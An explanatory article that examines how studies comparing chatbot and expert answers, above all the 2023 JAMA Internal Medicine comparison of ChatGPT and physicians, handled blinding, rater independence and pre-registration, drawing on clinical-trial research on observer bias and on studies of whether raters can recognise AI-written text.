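# Blinding, independent raters and pre-registration in comparisons of AI and expert answers

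## What did the study of chatbot and physician answers do?

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2023, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) compared physicians' answers with those of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released five months earlier. They took questions that patients had posted online and collected one answer to each from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Five health professionals, all of them among the paper's eleven authors, judged the answers. These raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of comparisons and rated the chatbot higher for both quality and empathy.

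Research of this kind has multiplied since. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that had found, by October 2024, 168 studies of how accurately language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer clinical questions. Researchers can often check accuracy against a reference answer, but empathy and helpfulness have no answer key. Those scores depend on the raters, and any bias in their judgment affects the result. Clinical trials have the same problem whenever someone has to judge how a patient is doing. Trialists guard against it by hiding from the raters who received which treatment (blinding), using raters with no stake in the outcome, and publishing their plan before they see the data (pre-registration). Ayers and colleagues blinded their raters, at least formally, but they did not use outside raters, and they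 mention no pre-registration.

### How the comparison worked

The team wanted to know whether a chatbot could ease physicians' growing load of patient messages. They could not test this on real messages to clinics, because ChatGPT did not then comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and removing every identifying detail might have changed the questions. So they used r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum of about 474,000 members where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers reply. Moderators check the health professionals' credentials.

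The team drew 195 exchanges at random from October 2022, each with a question from a different member and an answer from a different physician. They had aimed for 200, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 55-to-45 split in preferences. If a thread had two physician replies, they kept the first. The exchanges predate ChatGPT's release on 30 November, so no physician could have used it to write an answer.

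On 22 and 23 December the researchers put the full text of each question into a new ChatGPT session, so that no earlier question could influence the reply, and saved each reply. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so its scores don't show what AI can do now.

The five raters were Jessica Kelley, Dennis Faix, Aaron Goodman, Michael Hogarth and Davey Smith. Four are physicians. Kelley is a nurse practitioner, according to *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice* (2023), a press release from the Qualcomm Institute, the research institute at the University of California San Diego where Ayers works. Three raters evaluated each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations, or an average of 117 per rater.

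For each exchange, a rater read the patient's whole question and both answers. The team had put the answers in random order, labelled them "response 1" and "response 2", and cut statements that revealed the source, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence". The rater first chose the better response, then rated each answer on two five-point scales, one for the quality of the information (very poor to very good) and one for "the empathy or bedside manner provided" (not empathetic to very empathetic).

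Ayers and colleagues averaged the three raters' scores for each answer, a method they call crowd scoring. They defend it because the qualities being rated have no true value to check against, much as in figure skating. They treat the average as the raters' consensus and the spread of the scores as showing any disagreement.

### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations (95% confidence interval, 75.0% to 81.8%), but the interval doesn't show how five other raters would have chosen. The chatbot also scored higher than the physicians on every summary measure of the two scales.

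| | Chatbot | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Less than acceptable quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Mean empathy (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length in words | 211 | 52 |

The team chose a sample size large enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in preference, and the gap turned out to be 57. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from systematic error. If raters leaned the same way on every question, using a thousand questions instead of 195 would not reduce the bias.

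Ayers and colleagues print summaries of six of the exchanges, with their scores. In one, a patient who had splashed bleach in an eye was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote three sentences, starting with "Sounds like you will be fine", and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot's reply began "I'm sorry to hear that you got bleach splashed in your eye" and was three paragraphs long. All three raters preferred the chatbot's reply.

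In two of the other examples, the raters' overall choice did not simply follow their scores. For a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar, they gave the physician's list of warning signs a higher mean score for quality (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred the chatbot, which had scored twice as high on empathy. For a patient with a lingering cough, the chatbot scored slightly higher on both quality and empathy, but two of the three raters chose the physician. It is hard to know what "better" meant to them. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, called the question "rather vague" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* (2023), a set of comments from eight outside academics.

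The most obvious rival explanation for the preference is that the chatbot's answers were longer. Three quarters of the physicians' answers had 62 words or fewer, while three quarters of the chatbot's had 168 or more. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physician answers above the median length, the preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4%. Against the longest quarter of physician answers, the chatbot was still preferred, but the figure fell to 62.0% (interval 54.0% to 69.3%).

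Even this last comparison does not match the two sides on length, since the longest quarter of the physicians' answers begins at around 62 words. It also does not isolate the effect of length, because physicians who write more may also take more care, or may be answering questions that lend themselves to a fuller reply. Mirella Lapata of the University of Edinburgh concluded in the Science Media Centre's collection that, without a control for length, nobody can know whether the raters were judging style or content.

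### Blinding, independence and pre-registration

Blinding means withholding information that could sway the raters' judgement, such as who received the drug in a drug trial or, in this study, which answer came from the AI. It is meant to prevent observer bias, a systematic error caused by what the rater knows, expects or wants. Researchers have measured this bias in clinical trials.

Ayers and colleagues formally blinded their raters by giving the answers neutral labels, putting them in random order and removing telltale phrases. They also withheld any early results from the raters. These steps do not guarantee effective blinding, which means that raters cannot tell the source better than chance. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of ChatGPT's and physicians' advice on medicines, Krichevsky and colleagues formally blinded their three raters but found that all of them could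 reliably pick out the AI's answers.

The researchers knew this because they had asked the raters to guess which answers came from the AI. In a guess test like this, researchers compare the share of correct guesses with the share expected by chance (half, when there are two answers). The Alberta tool, a checklist that Ye and colleagues developed for judging how prone such studies are to bias, includes a similar check. Ye and colleagues explain that text from a language model has stylistic markers, so hiding its source may not be enough to blind raters.

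Raters can be independent in two senses. They are independent of the study if they have no part in its design, hypothesis, authorship or interests, even if they discuss the answers until they agree on a score. They are independent of one another if each scores without seeing or discussing the others' scores, which a study's own authors can do.

Both meanings of "independent" appear in the 2023 paper. In the caption to the figure that plots the ratings, Ayers and colleagues refer to "3 independent licensed health care professional evaluators" and to the principles of crowd evaluation. Crowd scoring averages separate opinions, so "independent" here must mean independent of one another. The raters were not independent of the study, since Ayers and colleagues write in their limitations that the raters "were also coauthors, which could have biased their assessments". The two passages are compatible,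 but a reader who saw only the figure could easily assume the raters were outsiders. Ayers and colleagues also do not say whether they tried to keep the raters from conferring, or how.

Pre-registration is a public, dated record of a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analysis, made before the researchers see the data. It lets readers distinguish tests the researchers planned from those they chose after seeing the results. A full protocol published in advance serves the same purpose. For example, the 2025 paper *Protocol for human evaluation of generative artificial intelligence chatbots in clinical consultations* committed the researchers to 40 clinical scenarios, four chatbots and 160 outputs, and named the one investigator who would know which chatbot produced each output.

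Ayers and colleagues state the assumptions behind their sample size, which is evidence of some planning. But they had several outcomes: the forced choice, the two scales, the cut-offs for "good" and "empathetic", and the comparisons by length. Without a dated record, nobody outside the team can check which of these they decided on before the scores came in.

| Safeguard | Status in the 2023 study | Detail |
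|---|---|---|
| Formal blinding | Present | Neutral labels, random order, telltale phrases cut |
| Guess test | Not reported | |
| Independence from the study | Absent | All five raters were authors |
| Independence between raters | Stated, without a description | One word in a figure caption |
| Pre-registration | Not reported | Sample-size target given |
| Inter-rater agreement | Not reported | Ratings publicly available |

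The article reports no registration, no guess test of the blinding and no statistic for inter-rater agreement, which measures how closely raters' scores for the same answers match after correcting for chance. Its supplements contain sensitivity analyses of the sample and of response length, and a data-sharing statement. The team could have registered the study or tested the blinding without mentioning it, but that would be an odd omission.

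In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed how researchers had rated answers to clinical questions. They too record no figure for agreement between raters in the 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, and no codebook, the written guide to what each score means. (Their table incorrectly lists the study as having 100 question-and-answer pairs.) They report that, of 14 studies with expert raters, only the one by Ayers and colleagues released its ratings. The data are in a public archive as *Replication Data for: Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT) Responses to Patient Questions*, which should allow others to calculate the missing agreement statistic.

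Researchers in 2022 had no guideline written for studies like this one. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025), known as CHART, was the first to deal specifically with chatbot health advice. Its *CHART Checklist* has researchers state how many raters there were, who they were, and whether they knew which chatbot they were assessing.

### Limitations, letters and outside reactions

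Ayers and colleagues raised many of the objections themselves. They name the use of forum exchanges as the main limitation, since a physician who knows a patient may write quite differently from a volunteer answering a stranger. They also concede that they had not pilot tested or validated their measures of quality and empathy, that the raters were co-authors, and that the raters may have mistaken length for empathy. The raters considered accuracy and made-up information only as part of their overall judgements, and nobody assessed either separately. Stanley Goldfarb, a physician who chairs the advocacy group Do No Harm, said in the Washington Examiner's *AI scores higher on empathy than human doctors* that the paper had "one of the longest sections" on limitations he had ever seen.

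The admission that the raters were co-authors was still easy to miss. The abstract describes them as "a team of licensed health care professionals", and the methods section identifies them by initials in brackets. In its press release, the Qualcomm Institute referred to a "panel" of professionals and quoted four of the five raters as co-authors, without mentioning that they had been on the panel. One of them, Goodman, called ChatGPT "a prescription I'd like to give to my inbox", but the remark was made after the results were in, so it is poor evidence of what any rater expected while scoring.

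None of the eight academics in the Science Media Centre's collection mentioned that the raters had co-authored the study. Three months later, in a summary for clinicians titled *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses*, Wallace (2023) wrote that having authors evaluate the answers, even blinded, "introduces clear bias". This is a stronger claim than the "could have biased" of Ayers and colleagues, and the study can't show which is right, because only authors scored the answers. Its design left room for bias, but measuring how much occurred, if any, would require a second panel of raters who were not authors.

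In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) praised the study but questioned whether the physicians and the chatbot had been doing the same job. The physicians were writing on Reddit, in the clipped style of a social network, while ChatGPT used its ordinary conversational tone. Vannacci and colleagues argue that the results might have been more comparable if the researchers had told ChatGPT to answer like a Reddit user. They also argue that a chatbot can learn to imitate empathetic replies without sharing or understanding anyone's feelings.

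The objection about Reddit would hold even if the rating had been flawless, because better blinding cannot make an unequal comparison fair. The conceptual objection matters less to the result, because the raters scored the empathy of a text and made no claim about what lay behind it. Cadiente, Chen and Pilkington (2023) published a second letter in the journal under the same title. Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023) replied in the same November issue, and Smith had been one of the five raters.

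Another complaint was that patients had not judged the replies. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued in the Science Media Centre's collection that perceptions of empathy may vary considerably between groups of patients, and that a study of replies to patients should ask patients to judge them. Ayers and colleagues had said much the same in their limitations. Ye and colleagues later included the point in the Alberta tool, where they give a physician rating empathy as their example of a possible mismatch between a rater and the quality being rated.

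Outside readers disagreed about whether the blinding worked. Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath accepted the claim of blinding and described a fair comparison "in a blind setting". James Davenport, also at Bath, thought the claim was "probably formally true" but added that "length and style surely made it obvious in practice". In Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* (2024), Robert Shmerling listed "incomplete blinding" among the study's serious limitations and thought the raters could probably recognise the source of at least some answers.

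The published word counts support doubts about the blinding. At most a quarter of the physicians' answers were longer than 62 words, and at most a quarter of the chatbot's were shorter than 168. So in at least half of the pairs, and probably many more, the chatbot's answer was more than two and a half times as long as the physician's. Length alone would have given a strong clue to any rater who had used ChatGPT even briefly in the winter of 2022. This doesn't prove that the raters noticed the clue or acted on it, and the paper contains no record of which answers they would have guessed were the chatbot's.

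## Why do clinical trials hide the treatment from those who judge the outcome?

Even if the raters in the 2023 study recognised the chatbot's answers, this would matter only if it changed their scores. The study cannot show whether it did, because nobody scored the same answers with the sources named. Clinical researchers have run that kind of test many times. In some trials, one assessor knew which treatment each patient was getting, another did not, and both scored the same patients. On average, the assessors who knew rated the new treatment more favourably. Estimates of the size of this effect vary widely, and some comparisons between separate trials show no difference.

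### Whom trialists blind, and why

Schulz and Grimes (2002), in *Blinding in randomised trials*, distinguish three groups who might be kept unaware of the treatment: patients, investigators (mainly the clinicians who treat them) and outcome assessors. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, list as many as 11, including pharmacists, statisticians and the people who write the paper. Four groups matter most here, and each can distort a trial differently.

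| Group | What can go wrong if they know the treatment |
|---|---|
| Patients | They feel or report what they expect, seek other treatment, or drop out |
| Clinicians | They give one group extra care, adjust its doses differently, or pass on their own enthusiasm |
| Outcome assessors | They score the same condition more generously in one group |
| Analysts | They make choices in the analysis that favour one group |

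The term "double-blind" is ambiguous about which of these people were unaware of the treatment. Monaghan and colleagues cite a survey in which trial authors gave it 15 different meanings, and most thought their own was the usual one. Since 2010 CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for trials, has told researchers to drop the term and state exactly who was unaware of what.

Most of these errors could not have arisen in the comparison by Ayers and colleagues. The patients had posted their questions and played no further part. The physicians had answered before ChatGPT's release, so it could not have influenced what they wrote. Physicians who write answers for a study might well try harder if they know they are competing with a chatbot. The analysts and raters could still have introduced errors. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies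 of blinding and found only one with usable data on analysts, and those data were too weak to support a conclusion.

The raters do the job of a trial's outcome assessors. They score what a "treatment" has produced, in this case a written answer.

### Randomisation and allocation concealment

People often confuse blinding with two other protections. Randomisation assigns treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Allocation concealment prevents whoever enrols patients from finding out the next assignment in advance. A doctor who knew the next patient would get the placebo might hold off enrolling someone very ill, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

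Blinding guards against bias after patients have been assigned to a treatment. Even if randomisation produces perfectly matched groups, an assessor who knows the assignments can still favour one group. Schulz and Grimes point out that researchers can always conceal the allocation but cannot always blind. In a trial of surgery against tablets, for example, researchers can keep the next assignment secret until it is made, but the patient and the surgeon will both know it afterwards.

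Ayers and colleagues had no groups of patients to balance, because every question received both kinds of answer. They randomized the order of the answers as part of the blinding.

### Outcomes that depend on judgement

How much an assessor's knowledge of the treatment can matter depends on the outcome. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* calls an outcome subjective if an observer has to use judgement or if patients report it themselves. Death is the standard example of an objective outcome, since an assessor's hopes can hardly change it. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) graded outcomes from 1 to 3 by how much they depended on the observer's judgement. Heart rate scored 1, a superficial infection of a surgical wound scored 2, and the Hamilton depression scale,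 which a clinician fills in after an interview, scored 3.

Some outcomes look more objective than they are. Monaghan and colleagues note, for example, that someone has to interpret the electrocardiogram to decide whether a patient has had a heart attack.

Empathy ratings fall at the subjective end, and they are even harder to check than depression scores. A depressed patient has a condition that an assessor can get wrong, and another assessor or a later examination may expose the mistake. No such check exists for empathy in a written answer, so if the raters in the 2023 study were biased, their scores alone would not reveal it.

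### Two neurologists for every patient

In a Canadian trial of treatments for multiple sclerosis, two neurologists examined every patient at each assessment, one who knew the patient's treatment and one who did not. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 2001, reprinted from 1994) compared the two groups' conclusions.

The trial had three groups. The first received the steroid prednisone and intravenous cyclophosphamide, which suppresses the immune system. The second took both drugs, with the cyclophosphamide by mouth, and had weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine removes and replaces the liquid part of the blood. The third had sham plasma exchange and placebo drugs.

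The blinded neurologists found neither treatment better than placebo, but the unblinded neurologists' scores showed a statistically significant benefit for the plasma exchange group at 6, 12 and 24 months. Noseworthy and colleagues concluded that blinding had kept them from calling an ineffective treatment effective.

The unblinded neurologists also knew which patients were on intravenous cyclophosphamide, yet their scores showed no benefit for that group. So knowing that a patient was on active treatment was not enough to raise the score. Perhaps the neurologists had higher hopes for plasma exchange.

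The disagreement changed the trial's conclusion, but it was not large. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) recalculated it in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, using the disability scores of 168 patients at 12 months. They used the standardised mean difference, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which lets researchers compare results from different scales. The unblinded neurologists' estimate of the benefit was 0.16 standard deviations larger than the blinded neurologists' estimate, with a confidence interval that easily included zero. However, they merged the treatment groups of any trial that had more than one, which would shrink a gap confined to the plasma exchange patients.

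### Trials that used both kinds of assessor

Hróbjartsson and colleagues searched for every randomised trial in which blinded and unblinded assessors had scored the same outcome on a scale. They found 24, and the 16 with usable data covered 2,854 patients with conditions from angina to facial wrinkles. For each of these 16 trials, they calculated the treatment effect separately from the blinded and unblinded scores, then took the difference.

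The blinded assessors' scores gave an average treatment effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The unblinded assessors' scores gave an effect 0.23 standard deviations larger (95% confidence interval, 0.06 to 0.40), an exaggeration of about two thirds.

If raters' scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, a bias of 0.23 standard deviations would shift the average by about a quarter of a point. In the 2023 study, the chatbot led by 1.5 points on empathy and 0.87 on quality, so a bias of this size would explain only part of either lead.

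But the average is a poor guide to any single study. Across the 16 trials, the difference ranged from 0.14 against the new treatment to 1.10 in its favour. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some assessors are neutral, and that some conscientious ones overcompensate for the bias they expect in themselves. They infer that assessors with a clear leaning are probably much more biased than average.

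The largest gap came from a trial of a wrinkle filler. The doctors who had given the injections inspected the patients in person, and their scores implied a benefit of 1.57 standard deviations. Three blinded investigators judged photographs, and their scores implied a benefit of 0.47. The photographs could explain some of that gap, since a fold of skin may look different in a photograph.

The same problem affects the review as a whole. In the ten trials where the two assessors used different procedures, the average gap was 0.30. In the six where they used the same procedure, it was 0.09, and the interval included zero. Hróbjartsson and colleagues did not think such differences explained their result, but 16 trials are too few to be sure.

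They also warn against taking agreement between assessors as a sign that there is no bias. The wrinkle trial had the largest bias in the review, even though its scale had a reported agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. So high agreement among the raters in the 2023 study would not rule out a shared bias.

### What a ratio of 0.64 means

Many trials record a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient relapsed. Researchers often compare such outcomes using an odds ratio, which is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. The odds in each group are the number of patients who had the event divided by the number who did not. If the event is bad, an odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

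To measure observer bias, researchers divide the odds ratio from the unblinded assessments by the odds ratio from the blinded ones. This ratio of odds ratios is 1 if both kinds of assessor find the same effect, and below 1 if the unblinded assessors see a bigger benefit. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), an earlier review by Hróbjartsson's team, found a pooled ratio of 0.64 (interval 0.43 to 0.96).

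Take a treatment that does nothing, in a trial where 40% of patients in both groups relapse:

- The true odds of relapse are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667 in each group, so the true odds ratio is 1.
- If unblinded assessors shift that ratio to 0.64 and judge the control group correctly, the odds in the treated group appear to be 0.667 × 0.64 = 0.427.
- Odds of 0.427 correspond to a relapse rate of 0.427 ÷ 1.427, or about 30%.

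A useless treatment would therefore seem to prevent a quarter of all relapses. With 100 patients in each group, this would happen if the assessors misjudged only ten of the 200, or 5%, all in the same direction. In the trials that Hróbjartsson's team reviewed, the median share of misclassified patients was 3%. Blinded and unblinded assessors could agree about nearly every patient and still reach different conclusions about the treatment.

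### Comparisons between trials

Most studies of blinding instead use a collection of meta-analyses, each pooling several trials of the same treatment, and check whether the unblinded trials in each one report larger effects than the blinded trials. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies of both types. When studies mixed objective and subjective outcomes, blinding the assessors made almost no difference, with a ratio of 1.01. For subjective outcomes alone, Page and colleagues give the ratio of 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes and the difference of 0.23 standard deviations for scales.

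The two figures for subjective outcomes each come from a single within-trial review by Hróbjartsson's team, while the figure of 1.01 for objective outcomes comes from comparisons between trials. The results differ in both method and type of outcome, and either could explain the difference between the figures. They therefore don't establish that unblinded assessors distort only subjective outcomes.

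A better test holds the method constant. BRANDO, a large between-trial study reported by Page and colleagues, compared double-blind trials with the rest. The ratio was 0.77 for subjective outcomes (interval 0.61 to 0.93) and 1.07 for deaths (0.78 to 1.48). This fits the idea that judgement leaves room for bias, although "double-blind" covers patients and clinicians as well as assessors.

MetaBLIND, a 2020 study by Moustgaard and colleagues, is the most serious contrary evidence. It covered 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials and examined the blinding of patients, clinicians and assessors separately. Where blinding was unclear, the researchers wrote to some of the trials' authors. In the 397 trials used to study assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), which means no average difference. The theory predicts more bias for more subjective outcomes, but the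 ratios showed the reverse, at 0.94 for the least subjective of these outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, although the intervals were wide. Hróbjartsson also co-wrote this study, so the conflicting results do not come from rival groups of researchers.

Applying each estimate to the useless treatment in the example shows how far apart they are.

| Evidence on unblinded assessors | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Apparent relapse rate if the truth is 40% |
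|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson's team (2012), within trials | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 30% |
| Pitre and colleagues, within trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | 36% |
| Pitre and colleagues, between trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | 35% |
| Page and colleagues, between trials, mixed outcomes | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) | 40% |
| Moustgaard and colleagues, between trials | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | 40% |

The within-trial figures deserve more weight because the two assessors score the same patients, with the same treatment and trial quality, so ideally only the assessors' knowledge differs. Separate trials differ in many ways. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment and twice the odds of complete outcome data. Pitre and colleagues add that trialists may take more care to blind when they see a high risk of bias. If so, the unblinded trials would be the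 ones where blinding matters least.

Some of these objections are weaker than they seem. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted separately for allocation concealment, missing data and trial size, and the result barely changed. They had counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded, which could hide a real difference, but excluding those trials had little effect. They could not repeat the analysis with only the trials whose blinding status was certain, because too few meta-analyses remained. They conclude that blinding may matter less than people think, or that their method may have missed its effect, and they advise trialists to keep blinding in the meantime.

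Pitre and colleagues assessed the evidence on whether the bias was large enough to matter, which they set at a 10% change in the odds ratio. They rated the within-trial estimate for yes-or-no outcomes as moderate certainty, the between-trial estimate as low, and an adjusted estimate from MetaBLIND's 397 trials as very low. They say the ratings would have been higher if they had asked only whether there was any bias.

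So knowing the treatment probably shifts assessors' scores, but the average shift may well be smaller than the ratio of 0.64 suggests. The within-trial evidence is also more relevant to AI comparisons, where the question is whether a rater who knew an answer's source would score the same answer differently.

### Blinded assessors in open trials

In an open trial, patients and clinicians know the treatment, usually because it can't be hidden, as is typical of surgery and psychotherapy. Researchers can often still blind the person who assesses the outcome. Schulz and Grimes describe photographing skin lesions before and after treatment and sending the pictures to someone outside the trial. They advise readers to put more trust in results judged by a blinded assessor, except for outcomes as objective as death.

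Many trials do not blind the people who assess outcomes, or do not report doing so. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010. Of 125 open trials in which someone had to assess the main outcome, only 26% reported blinded assessment, and 51% did not say either way. Blinded assessment was reported in 71% of trials where the assessor was not otherwise involved with the patients, but in only 24% where a physician or carer did the assessing.

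Blinding the assessor does not always prevent bias. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* (Kahan, Cro and colleagues, 2014) describes a committee that judges side effects from written summaries. If the person writing the summaries knows the treatment, they may overstate or understate a symptom, and the committee will unknowingly pass on the bias. Something similar can happen when researchers edit answers before raters see them. Ayers and colleagues made only a minor change, removing phrases that revealed the source, but a team that shortened or tidied the answers could easily favour one side.

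When blinding is impossible, trialists can sometimes choose an outcome that requires less judgement. Kahan and colleagues describe TRIGGER, a trial of two blood transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Each hospital followed a single policy, so its doctors knew which one their patients were under. The trialists therefore required doctors to confirm new bleeding by endoscopy, surgery or radiology, rather than diagnose it from symptoms such as vomiting blood.

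A drawback of this solution is that the outcome that is easiest to measure may not be the one that matters. For instance, a fall in haemoglobin is objective but can lag behind the bleeding. A researcher could likewise replace ratings of empathy with a count of phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". No rater's opinion would affect the count, but it would be a poor measure of whether a patient would find the answer kind.

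The problem is especially serious in psychological trials, because patients know whether they have had therapy and the outcomes are often matters of judgement. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 such trials published in leading psychiatry journals in 2023 and 2024. Researchers in 44 of the trials (85%) reported that assessors were blinded, but only 27 of those 44 teams explained how they had kept assessors from learning which treatment each patient had received.

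The 85% figure also overstates the protection. In half of the 52 trials, the main outcome was a questionnaire that patients answered about themselves. Kahan, Rehal and Cro would count the patient as the assessor here, and a patient in therapy is not blinded, even if the person collecting the form is. O'Keeffe's review is more reassuring about the 18 trials in which an assessor or clinician rated the main outcome. All 18 teams reported blinding the assessors, although five did not describe how.

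The most common precaution was to ask patients not to mention their treatment. Some teams also kept therapists and assessors in separate places, had assessors record any slip or guess the treatment, or brought in a new assessor after a slip. Two teams recorded the interviews so that a new assessor could score a masked version if the first had learned too much about the treatment. Even so, O'Keeffe notes, patients can reveal their treatment by using ideas they picked up in therapy. Raters who compare written answers face the same difficulty, but the clues are in the text they have to judge.

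## Can raters be kept from recognising an AI's answer?

Even with neutral labels and in random order, AI and expert answers still differ in length, layout, tone and wording, whereas a placebo in a drug trial can be made to look like the drug. In some studies raters recognised nearly every AI answer despite the labels, while in others they did no better than chance, or worse.

### Clues in the text

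How well people recognise AI writing depends a lot on their experience with it. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read 300 non-fiction articles, half from newspapers and magazines and half from AI models of the time, such as GPT-4o. Each AI article had the same title as a human one and about the same length. Four readers who never used chatbots for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles in the first batch as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were practically guessing, though they felt confident. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% of the AI articles in that batch and mislabelled only 3% or 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

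The experienced readers relied most on words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", followed by formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. The others looked for the wrong things, such as any unusual word or a neutral tone. The result shows how good experienced readers can be, but it doesn't measure the ability of most chatbot users, because Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader and then recruited four more with a similar background.

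*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies and concluded that people are generally unreliable at telling AI content from human content. Of 24 results for text, only two were clearly above chance. But Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, ignoring how many texts each one judged. By that method, two raters who recognised AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time do not count as clearly better than chance. The review is therefore a poor guide to small expert panels like the one used by Ayers and colleagues.

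Matching the length of medical answers makes their source harder to spot but does not fully hide it. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to answer ten patients' questions in about as many words as the clinician had used. They also corrected the clinician's typos and removed the chatbot's advice to see a clinician. They then showed 392 members of the American public one answer to each question, told them that half came from a chatbot, and paid a bonus for correct guesses. The participants identified 65.5% of the chatbot's answers and 65.1% of the clinician's. The study took place in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, so few participants can have had much practice.

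Moore, Magnante and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor AI?*, ran a much smaller test with an expert. They told GPT-3.5 to match the average length of three neuropsychologists' answers to five questions about dementia and ageing. A fourth neuropsychologist read all four answers to each question and picked out the chatbot's in four of the five sets. Random guessing would identify at least four less than 2% of the time. The rater's reasons, none of which concerned length, were that the chatbot's answers seemed more general, contained "internet information" and did not sound like the work of trained professionals.

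### Seventy drug queries in Hannover

The clearest failure of formal blinding comes from *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, by Krichevsky and colleagues. Hannover Medical School in Germany has a service that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The team took 70 consecutive queries from June to October 2023, nearly all about individual patients, and entered each one in German into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They gave it no role or word limit, and compared its answers with those the service's staff had written.

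Three of the paper's authors rated the answers: a resident with one year of experience, a resident with four, and a clinical pharmacologist with 23. The team hid the source of each answer in the same way as Ayers and colleagues. Each rater scored the quality of the information and of the language, chose the better answer and noted any factual errors.

| Rater's experience | Preferred the physicians' answer | Recognised the AI's answer |
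|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| 4 years | 68 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| 23 years | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |

All three raters gave the physicians a median quality score of 5 and the chatbot a median of 2. They recognised the chatbot in 209 of 210 attempts. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this amounted to "de facto unblinding" and could have led to confirmation bias. They suggest that the raters knew the chatbot's style from their own use of such tools, and may have known from the 2023 study that its answers tend to be longer. The median lengths were 186 words for the chatbot and 77 for the physicians, but the team did not examine which features the raters relied on.

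Mistakes probably helped raters recognise ChatGPT's answers. One answer described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and a clinician would be unlikely to expect a hospital pharmacologist to write that. But mistakes cannot explain every correct guess, because the most experienced rater recognised all 70 of the chatbot's answers, including 31 in which that rater found no factual errors.

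This makes it likely that the raters in the 2023 study could often tell the answers apart too, especially as those answers differed even more in length. The raters probably had less practice with ChatGPT, which was still new, but each evaluated more than a hundred exchanges on average. A rater who knows that every pair contains one chatbot answer can soon notice that one kind of answer is long and polite and the other short and blunt.

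The two panels nevertheless reached opposite verdicts, with the Hannover raters almost always preferring the physicians' answers. The neuropsychologist in the study by Moore and colleagues usually recognised the chatbot and still gave it the highest average score. So recognition alone does not determine which answers raters prefer.

### Treatment plans for body dysmorphic disorder

Raters were far less successful in *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* (Jonathan, Jaroszewski and colleagues, 2026). People with this disorder are distressed by flaws in their appearance that others cannot see. Therapists treat it partly with a graded list of exercises, which might start with looking in a mirror for a few seconds and end with going to a party without make-up. GPT-5 wrote ten-step lists for 72 invented patients, and specialists wrote lists for 18 of them.

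Three psychologists with long experience of the treatment rated all 90 plans. As a cover story, the researchers told them that trainees in a pilot programme had written the plans and that the team wanted outside feedback. The psychologists are among the paper's authors, but according to the paper they did not know the study's hypotheses when they rated the plans. They gave the two kinds of plan nearly identical scores for overall quality, 4.66 out of 5 for GPT-5 and 4.61 for the specialists.

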